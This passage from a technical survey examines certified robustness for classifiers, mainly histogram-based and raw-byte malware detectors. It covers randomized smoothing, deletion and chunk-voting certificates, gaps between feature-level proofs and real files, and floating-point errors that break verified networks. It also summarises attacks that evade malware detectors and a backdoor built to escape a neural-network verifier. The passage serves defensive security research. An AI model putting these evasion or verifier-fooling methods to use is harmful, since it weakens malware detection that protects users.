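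The argument does not require F to be continuous or differentiable. The theorem holds for "any deterministic or random function", and a parser error can count as one more label. Averaging over the noise also removes the jumps in binning. The step H(r − 0.25) becomes Φ((r − 0.25)/σ), a smooth curve whose slope never exceeds about 20 when σ is 0.02. The result resembles a soft histogram, but it comes from running the real code instead of replacing it.

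### The running example with noise

With σ = 0.02, only three crossings have a noticeable effect on the score:

| Reading | Edge | Chance of crossing | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.3085 | −1 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.0062 | −1 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.0062 | +1 |

The reading of 0.74 often crosses 0.75, but this doesn't affect the score. Each event that would change the score has a chance of less than one in a million.

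The original score is 15, so the label becomes B only if the score falls by at least 2. This requires 0.24 and 0.20 to cross while 0.55 does not, which has a probability of 0.3085 × 0.0062 × 0.9938, or about 0.0019. So pA is about 0.9981, and the certified radius is 0.02 × 2.89, or about 0.058.

The farthest permitted point is a corner of the box, where all eight readings move by 0.02 and the distance is 0.02 × √8 = 0.0566. The certified ball therefore just covers the box, provided the probability of 0.0019 is known.

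For a real pipeline, this probability is unknown, so a program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 runs to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to compute a lower limit on its probability with 99.9% confidence. To cover the corner at 0.0566, the limit must be high enough to put label B's probability below 0.0023. The true value, 0.0019, is so close to this threshold that 100,000 runs would succeed only about 42% of the time. About 115,000 runs would give a 50% chance of success, and 330,000 would give a 99% chance.

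A larger σ makes the task much easier in this example:

| σ | Probability of B | Certified radius | Probability of B must be below | Runs for an even chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0019 | 0.058 | 0.0023 | 115,000 | 330,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.0175 | 0.063 | 0.0297 | 1,800 | 4,700 |

Label B becomes nine times as likely, but the radius still grows, and the estimate can be much less precise. But on other inputs, more noise can reduce accuracy. When Cohen and colleagues tested the smoothed classifier on ImageNet photographs, it was 67% accurate at σ = 0.25 and 44% accurate at σ = 1. At the lower noise level, 49% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.5. Later work has raised that share to 71% at about the same radius.

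### A guarantee for a different classifier

The theorem is about g, which can disagree with the original pipeline. Suppose a file has the histogram (2,2,2,2), and both readings in the first bin are 0.249. Its score is 14, so the original pipeline gives it the label A. Under noise with σ = 0.02, each of these readings crosses the edge at 0.25 about 48% of the time, and a single crossing lowers the score to 13, which changes the label to B. If the other readings are far from an edge, B has a probability of about 73% under the noise, so g gives the file the label B.

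The developer therefore has to deploy g, and every classification then takes many runs. With 100 runs, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet image. It abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close to name a winner with the required confidence. Raising the number of runs to 10,000 cut abstentions to 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions by moving an input to a point where the vote is nearly tied. Certification is slower, at 110 seconds per image.

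The confidence level applies to each certificate separately. At 99.9% confidence, a service that certifies a million files could issue up to about 1,000 wrong certificates.

Gaussian noise is also poorly suited to small movements in many readings at once. With 1,000 readings, the corner of the 0.02 box is 0.63 from the original. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 runs even if every run returns the same label, so σ would have to be about 0.16 for the radius to reach the corner, and that is well over half the width of a bin. The cumulative constraints on shifted readings have no such limit. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the best possible when pA and pB are the only facts known about the pipeline, so a better analysis of the same vote wouldn't enlarge it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on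 other kinds of noise, which can certify regions that are not balls.

### Why files need a different kind of noise

Adding 0.3 to a byte doesn't produce a byte. Rounding would fix that, but Euclidean distance would still mean little because, as *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) points out, bytes are categories with no defined metric. The machine instruction with code 116 is no closer in meaning to instruction 117 than to instruction 3. Euclidean distance also applies only to inputs of equal length. If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a file, every later byte shifts by one place, and the new file differs from the original at almost every position.

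*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead measures distance by counting edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one byte. The only noise is deletion. The program removes each byte independently with probability p, classifies what remains, and repeats.

It may seem odd that deletions can protect against insertions and replacements. Suppose an attacker has made r edits. If the random deletions happen to remove every byte that the edits affected, the original file and the edited one leave exactly the same bytes behind, and the network has to give them the same label. This happens with a probability of at least p^r, so the winning label's probability μ can fall by no more than 1 − p^r. With two labels, the answer is safe as long as

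μ − 1 + p^r ≥ 1/2

Even a unanimous vote, with μ = 1, certifies only as many edits as keep p^r at 1/2 or more. For p = 99.5%, that is 138 edits. Huang and colleagues tested the method on MalConv, a convolutional network that reads raw bytes. On their first dataset, the median certificate was almost exactly at this limit for every deletion rate:

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified edits | Largest possible |
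|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

So for at least half the files, a better network could hardly have improved the certificate. Only a higher deletion rate could have improved it much, but accuracy drops sharply at 99.9%. On a second dataset, accuracy had already fallen to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%.

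An edit distance of 137 is only about 0.06% of a typical file, but Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches made by one widely used type of hand-written malware rule are triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. They also raised the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 edits, without losing accuracy, by requiring a larger majority before calling a file harmless. The smoothed detector was harder to fool than the original in four of six published attacks. Most of these attacks made far more edits than the certificates cover, so the certificates do not guarantee these test results.

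Each certificate takes between 1,000 and 10,000 runs, whereas trying every file within 128 edits would take more than 10^308 runs. The runs are also short. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the network processes one byte in 200, so a thousand runs process about five times the length of the file.

A fixed deletion rate of 99.5% leaves about 5,000 bytes of a one-megabyte file but only 50 bytes of a 10,000-byte file. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the rate depend on the input, for example on its length, and still provides edit-distance certificates. The proof is harder because an insertion can change the deletion rate as well as the file.

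### Voting on parts of a file

Attackers often add or overwrite thousands of bytes in one place, far more than these certificates cover. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) handles this case by cutting the file into chunks of z bytes, classifying each chunk separately and taking a majority vote. The program can classify every chunk, so the vote is exact and the certificate needs no confidence level.

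If a file is split into chunks of z bytes, overwriting a block of b bytes affects at most Δ = ⌈b/z⌉ + 1 chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each affected chunk can change its vote, which reduces the lead by two, so the file's label cannot change if the lead is at least 2Δ. For example, suppose a file has 200 chunks of 512 bytes, and the network labels 180 malicious and 20 harmless. The lead is 160, so Δ can be as large as 80, and an attacker can overwrite any block of up to 79 × 512 = 40,448 bytes without changing the label.

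The certificate is much weaker against scattered edits. In the same file, an attacker who changes one byte in each of 81 chunks could in principle reverse the vote. RS-Del certifies robustness to fewer changed bytes, but those bytes can be anywhere in the file.

Gibert and colleagues tested three networks that read raw bytes, on files of up to one megabyte from BODMAS. With 512-byte chunks, MalConv's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 96.1%. These are the shares of the test files that it classified correctly with a certificate:

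| Size of change, relative to the file | Overwritten block | Inserted block |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | – | 43.1% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

An inserted block adds new votes instead of reversing old ones, so Gibert and colleagues require a lead of only Δ. To keep the old chunks intact, they first pad the file's headers and sections to a multiple of z. Padding requires parsing the file, so the guarantee again depends on preprocessing code. The required lead appears slightly too small for some attacks. An attacker who adds a section to a Windows program normally has to list it in the header too, which changes an existing chunk and can reduce the lead by two. By the same counting, the lead should then be at least Δ + 1.

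In tests with real attacks, the chunk method did much better than random deletion. After an attack that added 10,000 bytes, MalConv still detected 95.8% of the malware with the chunk method, but 73.8% with random deletion. However, Gibert and colleagues report setting the deletion rate to 3%, "as in their original papers", whereas Huang and colleagues deleted at least 90%. At 3%, the formula for RS-Del can't certify robustness to even one edit. Unless Gibert and colleagues meant that they kept 3% of the bytes, the comparison doesn't test the method that Huang and colleagues recommend.

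DRSM (2024), by Saha, Wang and colleagues, is a similar defence that also votes on parts of a file and uses MalConv. Huang and colleagues object that it protects only against patches, which excludes many published attacks, and that it pads or trims every file to a fixed length.

### Classifiers that use histograms

None of these file-level certificates has been tested on a histogram. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) uses EMBER's 2,381 features, including its byte histogram, with an ensemble of decision trees. The program sets a random 20% of the feature groups to zero, adds Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining features, and takes a vote over 50 runs. But it adds this noise after the preprocessing, so even a valid certificate would cover only changes to the features, not changes to the file.

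The certificate is also flawed. Giri and colleagues compute its radius with the formula of Cohen and colleagues, which requires Gaussian noise on every feature, but any one feature here receives noise in only 8% of the runs. Suppose the trees classify a file as malicious exactly when one feature exceeds 2.5, and its value is 2.501. The feature is unchanged in 72% of the runs and noisy in another 8%, so the label is "malicious" about 76% of the time. With σ = 0.3, the formula gives a radius of 0.21. Yet lowering the feature by only 0.002 cuts the share of "malicious" labels to about 4% and changes the majority label.

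The voting may still be useful in practice. When Giri and colleagues disturbed 40% of the feature groups, the smoothed trees remained 99.3% accurate, while the ordinary trees fell to 90.3%. The noise in this test was random and similar to the noise used in training. A more realistic attack used a program that rewrites malware without changing its behaviour. On its own, this attack hardly affected either version, and the ordinary trees still caught 99.8% of the rewritten files.

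| Work | Changes covered | Classifier tested | Typical certificate | Runs per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Edits to any bytes | Network on raw bytes | 137 edits | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Gibert and colleagues | A block of bytes | Networks on raw bytes | 25% of the file overwritten, for 85% of files | One per chunk |
| Giri and colleagues | Changes to features | Trees on features, including histograms | None that is valid for files | 50 |

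The proof for random deletion applies to any classifier, so a developer could use it with a plain byte histogram. The histogram would probably change little under the noise, because a random sample of a file's bytes has nearly the same frequencies as the whole file. If 5,000 bytes remain and a byte value makes up 10% of the original, its share in the sample will typically be within about 0.4 percentage points of 10%. Features that depend on parsing couldn't be computed, since deleting 99.5% of the bytes destroys the headers.

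However, the gain for such a histogram might be small. By the bound on replaced readings, replacing 138 bytes in a file of a million changes the frequencies by less than 0.03% in total, and a network verifier may well be able to prove that the label holds for larger changes. Voting on chunks looks more promising because it could certify blocks far too large for that bound to be useful. Each 512-byte chunk would have its own histogram, averaging two bytes per bin, and the certificate would depend on how well a network can recognise malware from such sparse counts.

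## Do guarantees on features limit what an attacker can do to the raw input?

A proof about features covers a modified file only if the file's new features still lie in the verified set. Researchers disagree about how well such sets match what attackers do. A certificate from random sampling can apply directly to the file.

As in the running example, a set can include vectors that no permitted readings produce, which may leave a safe label unproved, or it can miss histograms that permitted readings do produce. Missing histograms is worse for security, because the developer has a valid proof that may not cover the attack.

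### What an attacker can change in real software

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out how an attack on a real file differs from an attack on a feature vector. The attack on a file has to meet four constraints:

- The attacker must have a way to make the changes automatically. Adding code may be possible where removing it isn't.
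- The program must keep its original behaviour. No algorithm can decide this in general, so the researchers define it by a set of tests.
- The file must look normal to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

*REPLICANT* (2026), on evading and hardening malware detectors, still uses these criteria.

Meeting the constraints often requires further changes. If an attacker adds a function call, the program also needs valid arguments for the call and the library that contains the function. Pierazzi and colleagues call the features altered in this way side-effect features. The new file has the features x + δ + η, where x is the original vector, δ is the intended change and η is the side effects. The attacker usually can't compute η in advance. Side effects can make an attack fail even if it works on the feature vector.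 They also mean that a small box describes real changes poorly, since code added to change one feature changes many counts in a byte histogram.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on DREBIN, a linear classifier whose features record which components an Android app contains. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps, their program copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones, taking a few minutes per app on average. The modified apps evaded both DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Forcing an attacker to change many features gives little protection when one piece of copied code changes many of them at once.

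### From feature vectors to working files

Other experiments show the opposite problem, in which attacks that succeed on feature vectors often fail when the vectors are turned into files. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked 13 neural networks with a gradient search that could switch any feature on or off. On average, the networks correctly labelled only 0.62% of the resulting vectors. The researchers then built PDFs from the altered vectors of 495 malicious files. The networks caught 35.23% of these PDFs, and many of the others no longer worked as malware. The attack failed 94.25% of the time if success requires a PDF that evades detection and still works as malware.

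A verifier that accepts every such vector as a counterexample will therefore reject many networks because of harmless files. However, the 94.25% figure doesn't measure safety, because Chen and colleagues built each PDF in only one way, and another way might have kept the malware working. They also ran an attack that mutated PDFs directly and checked in an isolated test machine that each one was still malicious. The ordinary network had withstood 98.78% of the attacks that started from feature vectors, but the direct attack evaded it for every starting file.

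### Hardening with altered features

Adversarial training makes a classifier more resistant to attacks by adding attack examples to its training data. Researchers can use it to test whether altered feature vectors are a good substitute for altered files, although it doesn't produce a proof.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared hardening with cheap, unrealistic examples and hardening with realistic ones. They then measured how many realistic attack examples each classifier labelled correctly:

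| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |

For malware, hardening with four times as many unrealistic examples made no difference. Hardening with a feature-level attack that satisfied all the researchers' rules for valid feature vectors still gave only 75.75%. That attack mainly changed byte frequencies, while the realistic attack also changed features that describe imported functions.

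On average, the realistic malware attack moved the features 42 times the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless file, while the feature-level attacks moved them about 0.02 times that distance. The classifier can't be certified robust over a ball around the original vector large enough to cover changes of the first size, because the ball would also contain the harmless file, which the classifier labels differently.

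The malware classifier was a random forest, which has no useful gradient, so the researchers ran the gradient attack on a separate neural network. Using a different model may also have made the examples transfer poorly, which leaves some doubt about the cause. In the botnet test, the realistic attack also edited features, though within rules for valid traffic, so the 100% is weaker evidence about raw traffic.

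Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that feature-level hardening worked for PDF malware detectors based on a file's content and metadata, but worked for those based on its structure only when they held "conserved" features fixed. An attacker can't change these features individually without breaking the malware. Detectors hardened this way also resisted other file-level attacks, while detectors hardened against a single file-level attack were fragile against the others.

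*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) instead recommends training on all changes that are feasible in real files, and only those. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that covering all of them is the difficult part.

### Attacks on the preprocessing

Verifying the network can't prevent an image-resizing attack. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes how an attacker can alter a large image so that it looks unchanged to a person but turns into a different picture when the program shrinks it for the network. The network may then correctly label the picture it receives. *Decamouflage* (2020) points out that the attack doesn't depend on the network, and according to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), the attacker doesn't need access to it.

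Whether a feature-level proof helps depends on what the attacker may change. Suppose a resizing routine keeps one pixel from each 8-by-8 block. An attacker who controls those 1/64 of the pixels can choose the whole feature vector, so limiting the number of altered pixels may not limit the features at all. But if no pixel can change by more than three brightness steps, no feature can either, and an ordinary robustness proof for the small image also covers the large one. This brightness limit also carries over to the features if the routine averages pixels.

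The code that runs before a classifier can also include a neural network. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that the security of Gmail's malware classifier depends partly on a network that identifies file types. Changing a few bytes in a file can make that network misidentify the file's type. A proof about the malware classifier alone would not cover this failure.

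### Why a failed gradient attack proves little

Binning blocks ordinary gradient attacks, because the gradient of the counts is zero almost everywhere, but this alone does not protect the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many defences against adversarial examples had made gradients useless without making the classifier robust. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a defence "shatters" gradients when it makes them nonexistent or incorrect, for instance by adding a non-differentiable step.

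Athalye and colleagues' Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real preprocessing to get the label and uses a smooth approximation only to compute the gradient. In the running example, the approximation could be the soft histogram with triangular weights. With these weights, the score falls by 4 points per unit as the reading rises from 0.24, so the attacker raises the reading by 0.02, runs the real code and gets a score of 14, the lowest that any permitted readings can produce.

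Later work supports the warning. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) reports that BPDA reduced many defences to 0% accuracy under attack. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) considers BPDA against pixel discretization, a method closely related to binning that rounds each pixel to one of a few values. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, says BPDA may become much weaker if the attacker also replaces the real preprocessing when computing the label.

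The simplest form of BPDA assumes that the preprocessing's output is roughly the same as its input. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes preprocessing that breaks this assumption. A histogram also breaks it, since it turns eight readings into four counts, but an attacker can still use a soft histogram as a differentiable substitute. Attacks that mutate files at random and keep the most successful versions don't need a gradient.

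### When a feature-level proof does cover the file

One argument for verifying features alone is that the detector takes no other input. Pierazzi and colleagues prove a version of this argument, showing that an attack on a file can succeed only if an attack on its features exists within the constraints that real files impose. So if a verifier rules out every feature-level attack within those constraints, it also rules out every attack on the file, including unknown ones.

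The theorem requires the verified set to contain every feature vector that a permitted change to the raw input can produce. Robinette and colleagues use small boxes, which may not contain all of these vectors.

Chen and colleagues chose their features and edits so that this condition would be easy to meet. A PDF's objects form a tree, and each of their 3,514 features records whether a particular path exists in it. Inserting anything under the branch that holds the pages can switch on at most 1,195 features. In the verified set, each of these can vary between its current value and 1, however many pages the attacker inserts. They rejected a detector based on counts because inserting pages could raise its page count almost without limit.

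During training, they added a penalty for the worst result that a sound bound allowed within each set. They then measured the share of about 3,400 malicious test files that each classifier provably caught after any permitted edit:

| Classifier | Delete in one branch | Insert in one branch | Delete in two branches | Insert anywhere | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% | 0.07% |
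| Network trained on edits to one branch | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% | 0.56% |
| Network also trained on unlimited insertion | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.99% | 1.89% |
| Monotone trees | 7.67% | 99.04% | 0% | 99.04% | 1.78% |

These are the closest results here to a file-level guarantee from a feature-level proof. Some of the certified rates are probably too low. A network trained only for unlimited insertion had a certified rate of 99.21% for insertion anywhere but 91.86% for insertion in one branch. The true rate for one branch can't be lower than the rate for insertion anywhere, because inserting anywhere includes inserting in one branch.

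The features use the shortest path to each object, and branches can share objects, so an insertion in one branch might change a path, and therefore the features, in another. Chen and colleagues don't formally prove that this can't happen.

The guarantee is also limited to edits to malware. When the researchers instead put malicious code into harmless PDFs, the network trained on edits to one branch detected none of them, and the network also trained on unlimited insertion detected 50.8%.

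The monotone trees in the table take a different approach, which Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) develop further in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. This approach combines features that an attacker can only raise with a classifier whose score never falls when a feature rises. If the original file scores above the threshold, every permitted modification of it does too, however large. The paper's 40 features include the number of sections in a program and the number of functions it imports, which are hard to reduce without the source code.

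Gimenez and colleagues advise against histograms because adding other bytes lowers a byte's share of the total. This objection applies to frequencies, but appending bytes can only raise raw counts. All the weights in the running example are positive, so a file with label A keeps it however many readings an attacker appends. However, each reading adds at least 1 point, so any file with 14 or more readings gets label A, whatever their values.

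A guarantee on features can therefore cover an attacker who shifts every pixel by a limited amount before averaging, replaces a limited number of the bytes counted in a plain histogram, or makes insertions that can only raise a monotone classifier's inputs. It doesn't cover an attacker who changes a byte that affects how the parser reads the rest of the file, or who can append unlimited data when the features are frequencies.

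### An experiment that compares the two guarantees

None of these studies reports certified rates for both features and files on the same detector with the same permitted edits. A direct comparison could use a network that reads only byte frequencies, with test files from BODMAS. The attacker could replace up to 138 bytes anywhere in a file, about the number that random deletion can certify for a network on raw bytes. For each file, the researchers would record:

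1. whether a verifier proves the label when each frequency can move by 0.001;
2. whether every permitted edit keeps the frequencies within that box;
3. whether the verifier proves the label on the exact set of histograms that the edits can produce;
4. whether a search over real edited files finds one with a different label.

The usual feature-level rate is the share of files that pass the first test. The file-level rate that this box supports is the share that pass both the first and second tests. If the file-level rate is much lower, the usual rate overstates the protection against these edits. The third test gives the file-level rate with a better set, and the fourth gives an upper bound on any correct file-level rate.

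The second test needs only arithmetic. Replacing 138 bytes in a file of n bytes changes any one frequency by at most 138/n, so every file of at least 138,000 bytes passes. In a 10,000-byte file, a frequency can change by as much as 0.0138, almost 14 times the limit. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with appended bytes. For a file of one million bytes, the same box covers any appended data of up to about 1,000 bytes, but one attack tested by Gibert and colleagues added 10,000.

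## Do proofs about an idealised pipeline hold for the code that runs?

Even if the verified set contains every feature vector an attacker can produce, the proof is about a model of the pipeline, not the program that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap. They would accept either verifying the program itself or showing that a guarantee about the model extends to it. Most proofs about neural networks do neither. They use real numbers, whereas programs use floating-point numbers and round almost every result, to about 16 significant digits in the usual 64-bit format. Random sampling avoids much of this problem because it runs the deployed code, but its theorem assumes ideal Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

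### One reading, two bins

Suppose a program sorts readings between 0 and 1 into ten equal bins. It can multiply each reading by 10 and drop the fraction, or it can compare the reading with the bin edges. Over the real numbers, the two methods always agree. For a reading of 0.3, Python gives different answers:

```python
x = 0.3
int(x * 10)      # 3, so the fourth bin
x >= 3 * 0.1     # False, so the third bin
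```

The 64-bit format cannot represent 0.3 exactly, so the computer stores the nearest available number, which is about 10^−17 too small. Ten times that number rounds to exactly 3. The stored value of 0.1 is slightly too large, and 3 × 0.1 rounds up to 0.30000000000000004, just above the reading. The same disagreement occurs at 0.6 and 0.7, but not at the other six inner edges.

Readings like these can be common because many instruments record a fixed number of decimals, even though a continuous quantity almost never falls exactly on an edge. If a file holds 1,000 readings spread evenly from 0.00 to 0.99, about ten equal 0.30, ten equal 0.60 and ten equal 0.70, so the two methods would put about 30 readings in different bins.

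### How NumPy assigns a bin

NumPy's `histogram` function combines both methods. When the caller asks for a number of equal bins, the current code in NumPy's *_histograms_impl.py* works as follows:

1. Compute and store all the bin edges.
2. Discard readings outside the range.
3. Subtract the lowest edge from each reading, divide by the width of the range, multiply by the number of bins and drop the fraction.
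4. If the result is one past the last bin, which happens for a reading on the upper limit, move it back into the last bin.
5. Compare the reading with the stored edges of its bin. Move it down one bin if it is below the lower edge, or up one if it has reached the upper edge, except in the last bin.

With ten bins, the third step puts a reading of 0.3 in the fourth bin, and the fifth step moves it back to the third bin. If the array holds 32-bit numbers, however, NumPy also uses 32-bit edges, so the reading and the edge round to the same value and the reading stays in the fourth bin.

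The fifth step also keeps bin assignments consistent when the formula changes. In version 1.16.2, NumPy's *histograms.py* multiplied by a precomputed factor instead of dividing first. The two formulas can round differently near an edge, but comparing each value with the stored edges removes the difference.

Users have reported unexpected results at bin edges for years. In the mailing-list thread *numpy.histogram not giving expected results*, a user divided ten zeros, one value of 0.05 and one of −0.05 into four bins between −0.1 and 0.1, and NumPy returned the counts (0,1,11,0). It put 0.05 in the same bin as the zeros because the edge it computed was slightly above 0.05. In another message under that title, a contributor told users to expect different histograms from data of different precision.

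The closed last bin causes a separate problem, even with whole numbers. Sorting 0, 1, 2 and 3 into three bins gives counts of (1,1,2), since 2 and 3 share the last bin. Butterworth complained in *np.histogram* (2011) that the function gives no warning when this happens.

*Numbering convention for inner histogram bins*, a forum thread about CERN's data-analysis framework ROOT, describes how numerical error put readings that fell on an inner bin edge into the wrong bin. A developer confirmed the fault and pointed to a fix that was waiting to be merged.

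### From a rounding error to a whole count

Inside an ordinary network, rounding errors usually stay small because each layer is continuous, so they can change a label only when two outputs are almost tied. At a bin edge, rounding can change the label even without a near-tie. The stored 0.3 and the edge above it differ by less than 10^−16, yet using one in place of the other changes a bin's count by 1, about 18 quadrillion times that difference. In the running example, moving one count between the first two bins changes the score by one point.

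Rounding could have a larger effect on Saxe and Berlin's byte-entropy histogram. A window made up of eight equally frequent byte values has an entropy of exactly 3, the edge between two entropy bins. Code that adds up rounded logarithms may get a value just below 3, which would move the whole window's counts to another row. A plain byte histogram doesn't have this problem because bytes are whole numbers.

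### Verified networks that fail when run

Proofs over the real numbers can fail in practice, although the published counterexamples concern networks rather than preprocessing. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR10). From each dataset, they took 32 images that the complete verifier MIPVerify had certified as robust. They dimmed each image until the verifier only just certified it, used the verifier to find the worst image in the permitted box, and then searched near that image with random changes of up to 2 × 10^−7 per pixel.

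They tested five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. These are the numbers of images, out of 32, for which the search found a misclassified input inside the certified box:

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, processor | 2 | 16 |
| Default method, processor | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 3 | 6 |
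| Winograd algorithm, graphics processor | 7 | 25 |

The total is 82 of 320 cases, 32 of them from Winograd, a faster method with larger rounding errors. The rates don't estimate how often ordinary images fail, because Jia and Rinard moved each image to the limit of what the verifier would certify. The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, so its looser bounds happened to provide a safety margin. Jia and Rinard also made CROWN give a false certification, but only by designing a special network.

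An attacker who supplies the network can do far more damage. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that adds 10^17, −10^17 and 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. A solver may add the 1 to 10^17 first. Because 64-bit floating-point numbers near 10^17 are 16 apart, the 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. A rounding error can cause a similar jump at a bin edge.

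The researchers used the neuron as a switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. Whenever the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. That pixel is black in every test image, and verification covered changes of up to 0.1, so the network was not robust on any image. MIPVerify reported 4.38% of the images as vulnerable, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor. Spreading the large weights over 20 or 50 layers made the switch harder to notice, and the verifier still missed it in nearly every test.

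Zombori and colleagues also found a defence that takes little compute: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The digit classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. About half of such changes permanently disable the switch. When the researchers chose a change that left the switch working, the verifier exposed the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images. They present this as a defence against their own attack only, and expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

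A verifier can control its own rounding errors and still be wrong about the deployed network. For example, it can correctly prove that the exact value of 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 lies in a narrow range around 1, but a device that adds the numbers in another order gets 0. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which covers the exact output, from practical soundness, which covers every output that the deployed hardware and software might compute. They built networks that detect features of their environment, such as the order and precision of operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. They conclude that none of the state-of-the-art verifiers they know of can guarantee the safety of a deployed network. They also prove that interval analysis and its variants, the current ways of achieving theoretical soundness, don't provide practical soundness.

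These last two attacks require control over the network's weights, so a company that trains its own detector is less exposed to them than one that buys a network along with a certificate. Edge errors in the preprocessing can occur without an attacker.

### Different preprocessing in training and deployment

A developer may train on features from NumPy and then rewrite the binning in C for the product. If the C code multiplies each reading by 10 and drops the fraction, its counts differ from NumPy's for readings of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. Storing the training data in 32 bits and reading live data in 64 bits also changes counts at these edges, even if both programs call `histogram`.

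Two functions in the same library can also bin the same value differently. Lightrun's copy of a NumPy bug report, *digitize is not the inverse of histogram (right limit treated differently)*, describes a mismatch between `histogram` and `digitize`, which returns each value's bin number. With ten bins from 0 to 1, `histogram` counts a reading of 1 in the tenth bin, while `digitize` puts it in an eleventh. A commenter on the report says that the machine learning library scikit-learn works around this by making its largest bin slightly bigger. xhistogram, another Python library, instead explicitly copies the rule in NumPy's `histogram`, so its last bin includes its upper edge.

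Omitting the range argument can cause a larger mismatch, because NumPy then uses the smallest and largest values in the data as the range. In the running example, the interior bin edges would be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the counts would be (3,1,2,2) instead of (3,1,3,1). The edges would also move whenever the smallest or largest reading changed, so the bound on shifted readings would no longer apply.

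There is little evidence about how often such mismatches happen. George and colleagues cite empirical studies of deep learning bugs that include preprocessing mismatches and wrong conversions between number types. These studies make the risk credible, but they don't establish a rate for histogram classifiers. As with generated code, a mismatch doesn't affect the proof about the network, but it can invalidate the measured accuracy and any lemma about the old bin edges.

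### A margin around each edge

The simplest way to allow for rounding is to prove the bound on the counts for a slightly larger shift than the readings can undergo. If readings can shift by δ, the user proves it for δ plus a small margin, which lets any reading very close to an edge fall on either side. For readings between 0 and 1, a margin of 10^−15 covers the rounding in NumPy's formula and in its edges, because each basic operation adds a relative error of at most about 10^−16 and the calculation uses only a few. Any earlier calibration or filtering needs its own error bound.

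The margin barely weakens a proof about shifted readings. The running example's label stays the same under every shift smaller than 0.05, so a proof for 0.02 still holds with the margin added. The margin matters more when an attacker replaces a few readings and leaves the others untouched. In the file with 1,000 two-decimal readings and ten bins, about 90 untouched readings lie on the nine inner edges, and the margin would make the bin of each one uncertain.

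Butterworth shifts the bins by a small offset instead. With two-decimal readings, moving an edge from 0.30 to 0.295 leaves every reading at least 0.005 away from it. This works for unaltered readings, but an attacker who can write arbitrary 64-bit numbers into the file can still place a reading next to the new edge.

Jia and Rinard warn against relying on margins for the network itself. Verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 proves nothing unless somebody has bounded the error of both the verifier and the deployed network. That bound is easy to derive for three operations on one reading, but much harder for millions of operations whose order depends on the hardware.

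### Exact numbers

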